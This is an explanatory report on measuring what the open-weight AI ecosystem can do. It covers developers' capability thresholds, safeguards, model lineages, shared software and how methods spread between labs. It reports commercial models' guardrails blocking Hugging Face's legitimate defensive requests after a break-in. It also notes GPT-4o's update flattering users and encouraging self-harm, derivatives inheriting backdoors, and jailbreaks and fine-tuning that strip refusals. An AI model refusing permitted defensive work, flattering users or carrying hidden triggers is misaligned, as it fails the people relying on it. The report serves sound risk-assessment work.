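# Assessing AI capability across an open ecosystem rather than one lab at a time

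## What changes when the thing assessed is an ecosystem?

AI capability assessment measures what an AI model can do, usually before release, to judge how much harm someone could do with it. A model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training and that determine the model's output for any input. Most of the measuring happens inside the companies that build the models. A company tests its newest model under a written policy, usually called a frontier AI safety framework, that links dangerous capabilities to precautions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Lawmakers have also built on these policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI,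 lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the results.

Each such assessment covers one company's products, but a person who wants to misuse AI can get a model from one developer, a modified copy of it from a stranger, the software that runs it from a third party and the hardware from a cloud provider. The open ecosystem consists of the developers, adapters, software libraries, hosting platforms and cloud providers through which people make, change and run downloadable models. Assessing what someone can do with all of it requires changes to the usual procedure for assessing one model.

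### How one company assesses one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the procedure in use. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. The biological part is the easiest to follow.

Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal lowers the score without showing that the skill is missing. Getting a model to show the most it can do in a test is called elicitation. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for a notable result. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade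 the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Specialists also worked with the model directly, and the biologists among them gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Anthropic then compared the evidence with two capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of dangerous levels of skill. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. No formula turns the scores into these verdicts, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)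 of June described the CB-2 judgement for the preceding model, Mythos 5, as "much less clear" than before.

Crossing a threshold calls for safeguards, meaning measures that stop people from misusing the model. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it keeps the history of its policy, describes a plan from 2024 with four layers:

- access controls that depend on who the customer is
- classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers as they pass)
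- slower monitoring of completed conversations
- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions

The last step is the decision to release. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. In September 2026, the company released two models with the same weights. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 had looser filters and went only to vetted users.

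In that arrangement, the verdict applies to the product, including its filters. In June the unfiltered Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as writing exploits for software flaws. Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5, but its filters passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic could release Fable 5 on the basis of this lower capability because it ran the filters itself. Anthropic's periodic risk reports have a wider scope than a system card, covering all of the company's models but no other developer's.

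### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Fable 5.1 is a closed model, which people can use only through an interface that its developer or a licensed host controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most open-weight models come without their training data or the software used for training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), though news reports often call them "open source". In the stricter sense, an open-source or "fully open" model includes the data and software too. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. It cites two attempts at a formal standard, from the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation. Tse and colleagues interpret both as treating openness as a spectrum that depends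 on which components a developer releases and under what licence.

The missing parts matter to anyone who wants to build a model and not just use one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build fully open search agents, explains that an organisation with only the weights can continue training a model and adapt it, but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data, change the original training objective or try another architecture. For misuse, the important point on the spectrum is instead where the weights become downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the loss of control there, because developers keep some operational control over closed models but cannot reverse an open-weight release.

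### What fails once the weights are public

The single-company procedure is designed for testing one deployed system. After an open-weight release there are many, because other people fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), merge it with others or compress it to run on cheaper machines. The original developer may never hear of these derivative models. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider a distribution of possible variants and to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. Under that standard, the lower of Anthropic's two figures, for the filtered product, would be irrelevant to an open-weight release.

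Assessing one lab at a time also assumes that each model has one operator. The company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody is in that position with an open-weight model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Whoever downloads the model becomes its operator. This can help defenders as much as attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, was investigating a break-in by an attacker who had used an autonomous AI agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the guardrails on commercial models blocked the company's requests for help, and it turned to an open-weight model instead.

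Nor do the safeguards stay on. A developer can publish filters together with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for a user to disable. Refusals that training has put into the weights themselves take more effort to remove, though the same researchers hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so that resistance to tampering can at best make the work onerous. The effort also has to succeed only once. A skilled team can strip a model of its refusals and upload the result, after which people with no such skill can download it and run it directly. (How much such changes add to a model's abilities is the matter of "How much can others add to a model after its release?")

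Finally, a company can take back a closed release. In 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In June 2026, three days after the date on the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July.

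In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the open-weight model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then, 404 Media reported, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, so Microsoft could not withdraw it. A developer can delay losing control of a model by giving selected testers access first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it still loses control when it publishes the weights.

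These contrasts are less sharp in practice. Closed models can be jailbroken, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their interfaces, which customers can use to override safeguards. Weights can also leak. Anthropic wrote in June that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unfiltered biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. The four assumptions hold for a closed model as long as its defences do, but they stop holding for an open-weight model on the day it is released.

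### Three meanings of "the capability of the ecosystem"

The capability of an open ecosystem can mean any of three things. The first is the capability of the best single model available, which public rankings measure. The second is the best result someone can get by combining a model, changes to it, software around it and hardware to run it on. The third is the developers' collective ability to build the next model.

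The quality of the best open-weight model, the results people get from combining parts, and the ability to build a successor can change separately. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the best open-weight model would stay as good as it is today. Results from combining parts would probably keep improving for a while, since people would still write better software around the existing models and hardware would still get cheaper. But building a successor would become much harder for anyone without their own training data and methods. *Project Greenhouse* says that an organisation in this position, having relied on adapting other people's releases, reaches a "dead end".

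The combined result matters most for near-term misuse because it is what a person can do now with what is available. From here on, "ecosystem capability" refers only to this combined result. The collective ability to build the next model affects how fast ecosystem capability will grow. That ability can't be sharply separated from that of the closed companies because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, open and closed developers regularly adopt each other's techniques.

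### A working definition

Ecosystem capability is the best performance on a task that a given kind of actor can get, at a given budget, from any combination of available parts. As a formula (a working definition made for this purpose, not an established one):

C(d, a, B, t) = max E[ score on d using (m, x, h, k) ]

The maximum runs over every combination of model *m*, modification *x*, agent harness *h* and computing power *k* that an actor of type *a* can reach with budget *B* at date *t*. The E stands for expected value, the average over many runs, because the same set-up may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. One example for each variable:

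- *d*, the task: writing a program that exploits a known flaw in a web server, with the score being the share of test servers on which it works.
- *a*, the actor type: a hobbyist who can install software but has never trained a model.
- *B*, the budget: 500 dollars, enough to rent a powerful processor for some days but not to hire anyone.
- *t*, the date: on 11 June 2026 a paying customer could use Fable 5, and on 13 June the same customer could not.
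- *m*, the model: gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025.
- *x*, the modification: extra training after which the model no longer refuses.
- *h*, the agent harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts: a program that lets the model run its own code, read the error message and try again.
- *k*, the computing power: the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic study of open-weight release, so the hardware decides which of them the actor can run.

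*m* can be more than one model, and the models need not be open-weight. An actor may pay for a closed model, with its safeguards in place, and use it alongside a downloaded one. To find out what the open ecosystem permits by itself, an assessor restricts *m* to open-weight models. The set of available models can then hardly shrink over time, because copies persist, whereas a set that includes closed models can shrink, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June.

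The budget forces trade-offs among the other terms, since money spent on fine-tuning can't be spent on repeated attempts. A strong component can therefore be a poor buy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of finding software flaws, fixes the quality instead of the budget and compares the total cost of whole pipelines. A cheap open-weight model may lower that total as a first filter inside a well-built harness. But if it produces more candidate flaws and a smaller share of them are real, the money it saves at one stage may be lost at another.

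Actor type deserves as much attention as the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave chemists and other testers more help on scientific tasks the more expertise they had and the more effort they put into elicitation. Non-specialists also did significantly better than a comparison group that had only the internet. The same weights therefore give different values of C for different people. Tse and colleagues sort actors into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. These tiers would serve as a scale for *a*.

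### Why the best model is too low a figure and the sum too high

The formula takes its maximum over a set of combinations that includes the best single model, run as published with a plain harness. That model's score is therefore a lower bound on ecosystem capability, which may be a good deal higher. This holds only if the actor can run the model under the conditions of the test, so a ranking that puts a huge open-weight model first doesn't establish what someone with a 16-gigabyte laptop can do.

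An assessor who tries out modifications and harnesses will get closer to the true figure, but from below. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get tighter upper bounds on a model's worst-case behaviour. That seems too generous, at least in the terms used here, because a more inventive team with the same budget might do better, so the test team's result is still a lower bound. An upper bound needs a further argument that nobody is likely to find a much better combination.

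Adding up the strengths of all developers errs in the other direction. Take ten problems, of which model A solves numbers 1 to 6 and model B solves numbers 4 to 9. The scores add up to 12 out of 10, which is absurd, because three of the problems count twice. Together the models cover nine. Even nine is out of reach unless the actor can tell which model's answer to trust on each problem, and for many harmful tasks checking an answer is itself difficult and expensive. (A good combination might also crack the tenth problem, which neither model solves alone. That possibility is the reason to test combinations and not infer their results from separate scores.)

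Some strengths do not combine at all. A modification made for one model may not work on another with a different design, and a developer's weights do not come with its training data, unpublished methods or staff. Adding up the strengths of all developers describes a nonexistent actor who owns everything and has an unlimited budget.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Capability is one ingredient of risk, together with how many people would try to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves. Two measures of risk recur in debates about release. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Absolute risk is the total risk present after the release, whatever share of it the release caused. If a certain kind of group has a 2.0 per cent chance of carrying out an attack with the tools that exist today, and a new model raises it to 2.2 per cent,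 the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk is 2.2 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

OpenAI used the marginal measure when it assessed gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls it "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. OpenAI gave it more weight than in earlier releases because so little can be done about an open-weight model once it is released. Anthropic reasoned similarly about a closed model when it objected to the order of June 2026, arguing that the flaws a jailbroken Fable 5 had found in a demonstration were minor and that other publicly available models could find them without a jailbreak.

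Both arguments need a baseline, which is the ecosystem's capability just before the release. A developer that compares its model with only the best rival model, as published, will set the baseline too low and overstate what its release adds. The baseline also moves. Ten successive releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would take the invented group from 2.0 to 4.0 per cent, while each assessment would show the same small increase. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review such cumulative trends periodically. The section "How should release decisions and rules take the ecosystem into account?" covers the dispute over whether marginal or absolute risk should govern a release.

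## What is the open ecosystem made of, and how tightly is it connected?

The descendants of one language model, IBM's Granite 3.1, show how models in the open ecosystem build on one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports 146 of them on Hugging Face. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tuned versions and thirteen as compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but these extended the family to five generations. Someone who downloads a last-generation model may get weights that several strangers have altered in turn.

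In the formula for ecosystem capability, base-model developers supply *m*, the people who alter their models supply *x*, harness writers supply *h* and cloud providers supply much of *k*. Software libraries and sharing platforms have no separate term, but they affect how easily and cheaply an actor can combine the other parts.

### Base models and their descendants

Training a base model from scratch usually costs far more than any later change to it, so few organisations do it. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, names the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as recent leaders among open-weight developers. It adds that the American chip maker NVIDIA plans to invest $26 billion in open-weight models over five years.

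Other people then fine-tune, merge or compress these models. They usually compress a model through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory needed to about a quarter but lowers quality somewhat. Some people instead train an add-on, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones, which stay unchanged.

Laufer and colleagues looked at all 1.86 million models that Hugging Face listed when they collected their data. Uploaders can name a model's parent, and the researchers used these declarations to draw family trees. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but many trees are flat, with a large number of models derived directly from one original.

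The researchers found 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tuned model has only one parent in these trees, so each chain of a given length ends in a different model. About 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models (40,922 of 191,072) therefore came from a model that someone had already fine-tuned, and about 6 per cent had been through at least three rounds of fine-tuning. The models are more closely connected than these counts reflect, because many uploaders declare no parent and the researchers treated different sizes of one developer's model as unrelated.

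Derivatives inherit their parents' weights more reliably than their documentation. A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards marked as automatically generated. The licence also changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. Derivatives that drop it most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and neither has such provisions. An assessor who starts from a derivative's page may therefore find few of the original developer's warnings.

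### Which models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads rather than models, because a count of models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. It uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, allows one download of a model per user per day, and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Automatic software keeps downloading old models after people have stopped using them, so the paper compares countries and developers using only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

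Share of downloads by origin of the uploader, from Longpre and colleagues:

| Origin | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individuals | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

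Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together accounted for 14 per cent of the recent downloads. The largest single uploader, a group called lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent. It trains no base models, but converts other people's models into formats that run efficiently on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22 per cent. The table groups downloads by uploader, so a Qwen model downloaded from lmstudio-community counts towards an online group's share. The figure for China therefore probably understates how much people rely on Chinese base models.

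For the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads, annotators also recorded how each one was made. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 per cent of downloads in this sample, continued pretraining (more training of the general kind that produced the base model) for 16 per cent and quantization for 4 per cent. Longpre and colleagues put the share of systems with "2+ series of derivations" at 7 per cent. It isn't clear what that figure covers, since the shares they give for separate second-round methods add up to 16 per cent.

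On either figure, most downloads go to base models and their direct derivatives, so an assessor with limited time should test those first. But harm doesn't follow popularity. A derivative with 50 downloads, which this study would have left out, could matter more than one with a million if the people who downloaded it were looking for exactly what it does.

Both studies have gaps that matter here. Only about a fifth of 2025 downloads were of models that generate text, and most of the rest were of models that classify text, process images or handle sound. The data end in August 2025, before the release of most of the open-weight models that assessors now worry about. Neither study covers ModelScope, a Chinese platform with a similar role to Hugging Face.

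### Software that many models share

A file of weights does nothing by itself. Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, contains the code that defines many different model designs and loads their weights, and Laufer and colleagues found that it was the library uploaders listed most often. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang run a model on data-centre processors for many users at once, while llama.cpp is popular for running quantized models on personal computers. Other libraries support reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NVIDIA (2025) released libraries and practice environments of this kind, along with training data, when it published its Nemotron 3 models. (How training methods themselves spread is the subject of the next section.)

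Nobody has a good count of how many people use each library. One sign of vLLM's reach is that its automated tests download a small, old model, OPT-125M, so often that Longpre and colleagues cite it as a distortion in the download figures. The chief executive of LangChain, which makes frameworks for building agents, reports over 100 million downloads a month, but automated processes can inflate the count for software just as they do for models.

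Because models share software, the ecosystem's capability can rise without a new model. Suppose an update to a serving program halves the cost of running every model it supports. An actor who could afford 100 attempts at a task can now afford 200. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 63 to 87 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts are rarely independent and the actor has to recognise the successful one. The developers of the cheaper models would have no reason to repeat their safety tests.

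Agent harnesses are nearly as interchangeable. PinchBench tests how well models complete tasks as agents, running each model in the same open harness, OpenClaw. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports scores of 85.6 per cent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters), 84.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) and 84.1 per cent for GLM-5 (744 billion). Either a good harness makes up for much of the difference between models or the test is too easy to show it, and the scores alone can't settle which. But they show that one harness can run models from competing developers in two countries.

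Attackers can mix parts in the same way. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn. Citing public reports, the committees write that the attacker used an open-source tool for AI penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), powered by a DeepSeek model. Testing the DeepSeek model alone would not have measured whatever the tool added.

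### Who supplies the computing power

In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for its model Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it, because demand exceeded the company's computing capacity. It still planned to publish the model's weights that month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explains why in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, cloud companies can offer the model on processors they have already bought, and Moonshot reaches customers it couldn't serve itself. Chan calls this "an amplifying effect". Moonshot can also keep selling access through its own interface. The strategy is especially attractive to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

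A small company with few processors can release a model that the largest cloud companies then run at scale, so a developer's own resources are a poor guide to how widely people will use its model.

The users, however, depend on those companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored in 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so it would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them, compared with one for gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour per processor, the 18 would cost 36 dollars an hour, or about 26,000 dollars a month. The hobbyist with 500 dollars in the working definition could run the model for about 14 hours. Newer processors have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but each rents for more.

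A common design called mixture-of-experts helps only partly. A model built this way uses a fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. This reduces computation, but the next token may need different parameters, so all of them usually have to stay in memory.

Paying a host for each request is much cheaper for a light user, because the host shares the same processors among many customers. It also gives the model an operator again, who can watch for misuse. A host can do this only for its own customers, though, and someone it turns away can try another. (Hosts' legal duties come up in "How should release decisions and rules take the ecosystem into account?")

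Hosts don't offer every model. Laufer and colleagues found that only about 6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face were ready to use through its hosting services. Someone who wants an obscure derivative, such as one altered to stop it refusing requests, will often have to rent processors and set the model up themselves. The cloud provider can then tell that a customer is using the processors, but not necessarily which model is running or what it's doing.

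Most people use much smaller models. According to Longpre and colleagues, the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. A few users with powerful hardware raised the mean. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads were still of models that would fit on an ordinary laptop.

Small models also improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a model that fits on a consumer graphics card can match the best models' performance a year or less after they reach it. The estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch has listed no newer one. If the estimate still holds, people will always depend on hosts for the newest capabilities, but only until small models catch up on each one. A host that blocks a dangerous use today would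 then delay it by about a year, after which the actor could do the same thing at home.

### How widely people use open-weight models

Estimates of use differ so much that they must measure different things. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing MIT researchers, reported in March that open models made up about 20 per cent of all model usage and cost 87 per cent less on average. Longpre and colleagues cite a study that likewise gives closed models 80 per cent of usage, but 95 per cent of revenue.

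In July, by contrast, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places in OpenRouter's ranking by tokens processed per week. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Longpre and colleagues had considered it as a source but rejected it because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that have no interface elsewhere. Its customers can also easily switch to a cheaper model, so the ranking probably reflects what price-conscious developers choose rather than what the whole economy uses.

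The House committees tried to find out what individual companies do by requesting documents and briefings over seven months from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted AI developers and security executives, and received classified briefings. They first found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". The companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

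The three companies illustrate the trend but can't show how common it is. The committees' chairmen, who compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and want Congress to act, also had a reason to stress the danger. Still, the gap they describe is real. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy, without any of them learning where it came from. Download logs don't help, since one download may serve a single student or ten million customers. (The technical means of tracing a derivative belong to "Can the whole ecosystem be tracked?")

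### How one flaw reaches many systems

Every derivative starts from a copy of its parent's weights, including the parent's flaws. These could include a habit of writing insecure code or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes such a model on contracts. The training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on contracts, and if the flaw has nothing to do with those contracts, nothing in the training corrects it.

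Further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the committees' claim that each adapted copy carries the original model's training and behaviour is too strong as a general rule. The coding company Cognition has released a test for alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the test showed that additional training could reduce those risks. But somebody has to know about a flaw before they can train against it, and the shrinking model cards make that less likely with each generation. Neither of the Hugging Face studies measured how often flaws survive adaptation. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble one another, but they compared the text on the models' pages, not the models' behaviour.

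A flaw in shared software can affect models from different families. Many older model files use a format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when the file is opened, so a malicious upload can take over the machine of anyone who loads it. Hugging Face developed a replacement, Safetensors, which holds only data. Laufer and colleagues found it in 6.6 per cent of models with weights, while Longpre and colleagues could read a Safetensors entry for 23.6 per cent of their more heavily downloaded set. Both figures count every model equally, regardless of popularity, so the share of downloads in the safer format may be much higher. Groups that convert models are another shared point of failure. If lmstudio-community had made the same mistake in everything it converted, about one in six of the recent downloads would have contained it.

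Sharing parts makes failures coincide, even if it doesn't make them more likely. Suppose 100 companies each face a 2 per cent chance of a serious AI fault in a given year. If they use unrelated systems, about two of them will have a fault in a typical year, and the chance of all 100 failing together is practically zero. If they all run the same model and the fault lies in that model, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 100 fail together, and otherwise none do. The average is two companies a year in both cases, and an assessor who looks at one company at a time would see no difference.

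Models are also harder to fix than libraries. When a library's maintainers publish a corrected version, users get the fix by installing it. A developer can publish corrected weights, but each derivative still contains the old ones until someone repeats the fine-tuning or compression on the new weights. The committees estimate that replacing such derivatives can take months of work.

### What alliances of open developers share

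Some connections between developers are formal. In March 2026 NVIDIA launched the Nemotron Coalition, whose members agreed to build a model together (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI would create the base model on NVIDIA's cloud, and the others would contribute data, evaluations and specialist knowledge for its further training. Cursor, for example, offered test data from real programming work. The coalition started with eight members, and NVIDIA now lists twelve. NVIDIA promised to publish the model and to base its Nemotron 4 family on it. Pooling resources in this way adds to the developers' collective ability to build the next model, and no test of an existing model would measure that ability.

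The Open Secure AI Alliance is much larger but shares less. NVIDIA started it in July 2026 to develop open tools for defending software and AI agents, and by August it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face and the vLLM project. In September it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expected the move to make companies more willing to contribute because one chip maker would no longer control the alliance.

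Most members publish their own tools as part of the alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists a research harness from NVIDIA and a Microsoft harness in which several AI agents search for software flaws and debate whether they are real. Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation so that a neutral body can look after it. Later contributions include a scanner that checks models for jailbreaks and data leaks, and small models that specialise in security.

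The main joint product so far is a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, to which companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. This would suit an ecosystem with shared flaws, because the first company to run into a problem could alert the others that use the same part. The proposal was still the only request for comments on the website of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* campaign after the move to the Linux Foundation.

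OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not in the alliance at its launch, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out, and the list of founding partners also omits DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Yet NVIDIA's main example of why defenders need open models is the July break-in at Hugging Face, after which Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. An incident exchange without these developers could warn the people who use their models, but it couldn't rely on the developers to correct the weights.

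The alliance's tools also add to what anyone can combine. Capital One, Visa and Cloudflare have all released harnesses that help AI agents find vulnerabilities so that they can be fixed. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models for attacks but argues that the models help defenders more. Whether or not that is right, an assessor measuring the ecosystem's ability to find software flaws should include these harnesses among the values of *h*, because attackers can download them too.

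## How do capabilities pass from one developer to another?

Members of NVIDIA's alliances share some tools and one jointly built model, but AI developers also learn from one another without any agreement. A team publishes a method and its rivals use it, a researcher changes employer, or a company trains its model on text generated by another company's model. These transfers affect how quickly the best open-weight models improve. They can also bring an ability that first appeared in a closed model to one that anyone can download.

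Most open-weight developers need help from others because they have much less computing power than the leading closed companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) describes three ways to make up for such a gap: inventing better methods, replicating those of the leading companies, and using the outputs of stronger models. Only invention could put a developer with less computing power in the lead, because the other two depend on what another developer has already done.

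A method narrows the gap between developers only if it helps the poorer one more. If a new technique halves everyone's training costs, a company with ten times its rival's computing power keeps that advantage. The relative gap is the right measure for competition between companies. For misuse, the absolute level of capability matters too, because a technique that helps everyone equally still increases what a person can do with an open-weight model.

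### Inventing methods with less computing power

DeepSeek has shown that a company with a modest budget can invent methods that others want. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so those two become more likely and the other six less likely. GRPO doesn't need the second large model that earlier methods used to estimate how good an answer ought to be. According to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, a 2025 survey of 19 developers, DeepSeek introduced GRPO in an experimental mathematics model before using it for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

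Scarcity may even encourage this kind of work, because a company short of processors has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing, while a rich company loses far more if a gamble on a giant training run fails. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions also save more at larger scale, which favours whoever can train the largest models. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho therefore sees no reason to expect poorer developers to invent faster, and suspects they invent more slowly.

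That seems right for any single company. But open-weight developers don't each have to make every discovery if they can use the ones others publish.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot took from each other

DeepSeek and Moonshot have exchanged methods in both directions, and their technical reports record the details.

Moonshot adopted a memory-saving method from DeepSeek called multi-head latent attention (MLA), which appeared with DeepSeek's V2 model in May 2024. When a language model processes a token, the attention mechanism compares it with earlier tokens to find the relevant ones. The model stores some numbers about each earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and this store (the KV cache) becomes very large in a long conversation. MLA compresses what the model stores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, contrasts it with the common alternative, grouped-query attention,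 which stores fewer sets of numbers and shares them between parts of the model.

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on its model of that name, gives typical sizes of 576 numbers per token in each layer with MLA and 2,048 with grouped-query attention. In a model with 61 layers that stores each number in 16 bits, a 128,000-token conversation would take up about 9 gigabytes with MLA instead of 32. A host could therefore fit more than three times as many such conversations into the same memory.

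DeepSeek used MLA again in V3, which it released in December 2024. Two months later Moonshot AI published Moonlight, a small model with an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K2* announcement. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares its design with V3's line by line. Both models have 61 layers, and both use eight "experts" (specialised blocks of parameters) per token, plus one that is always active. But Moonshot raised the total number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, from 128 to 64. Moonshot tested the effect of doubling the heads and found that it improved the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, while going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent.

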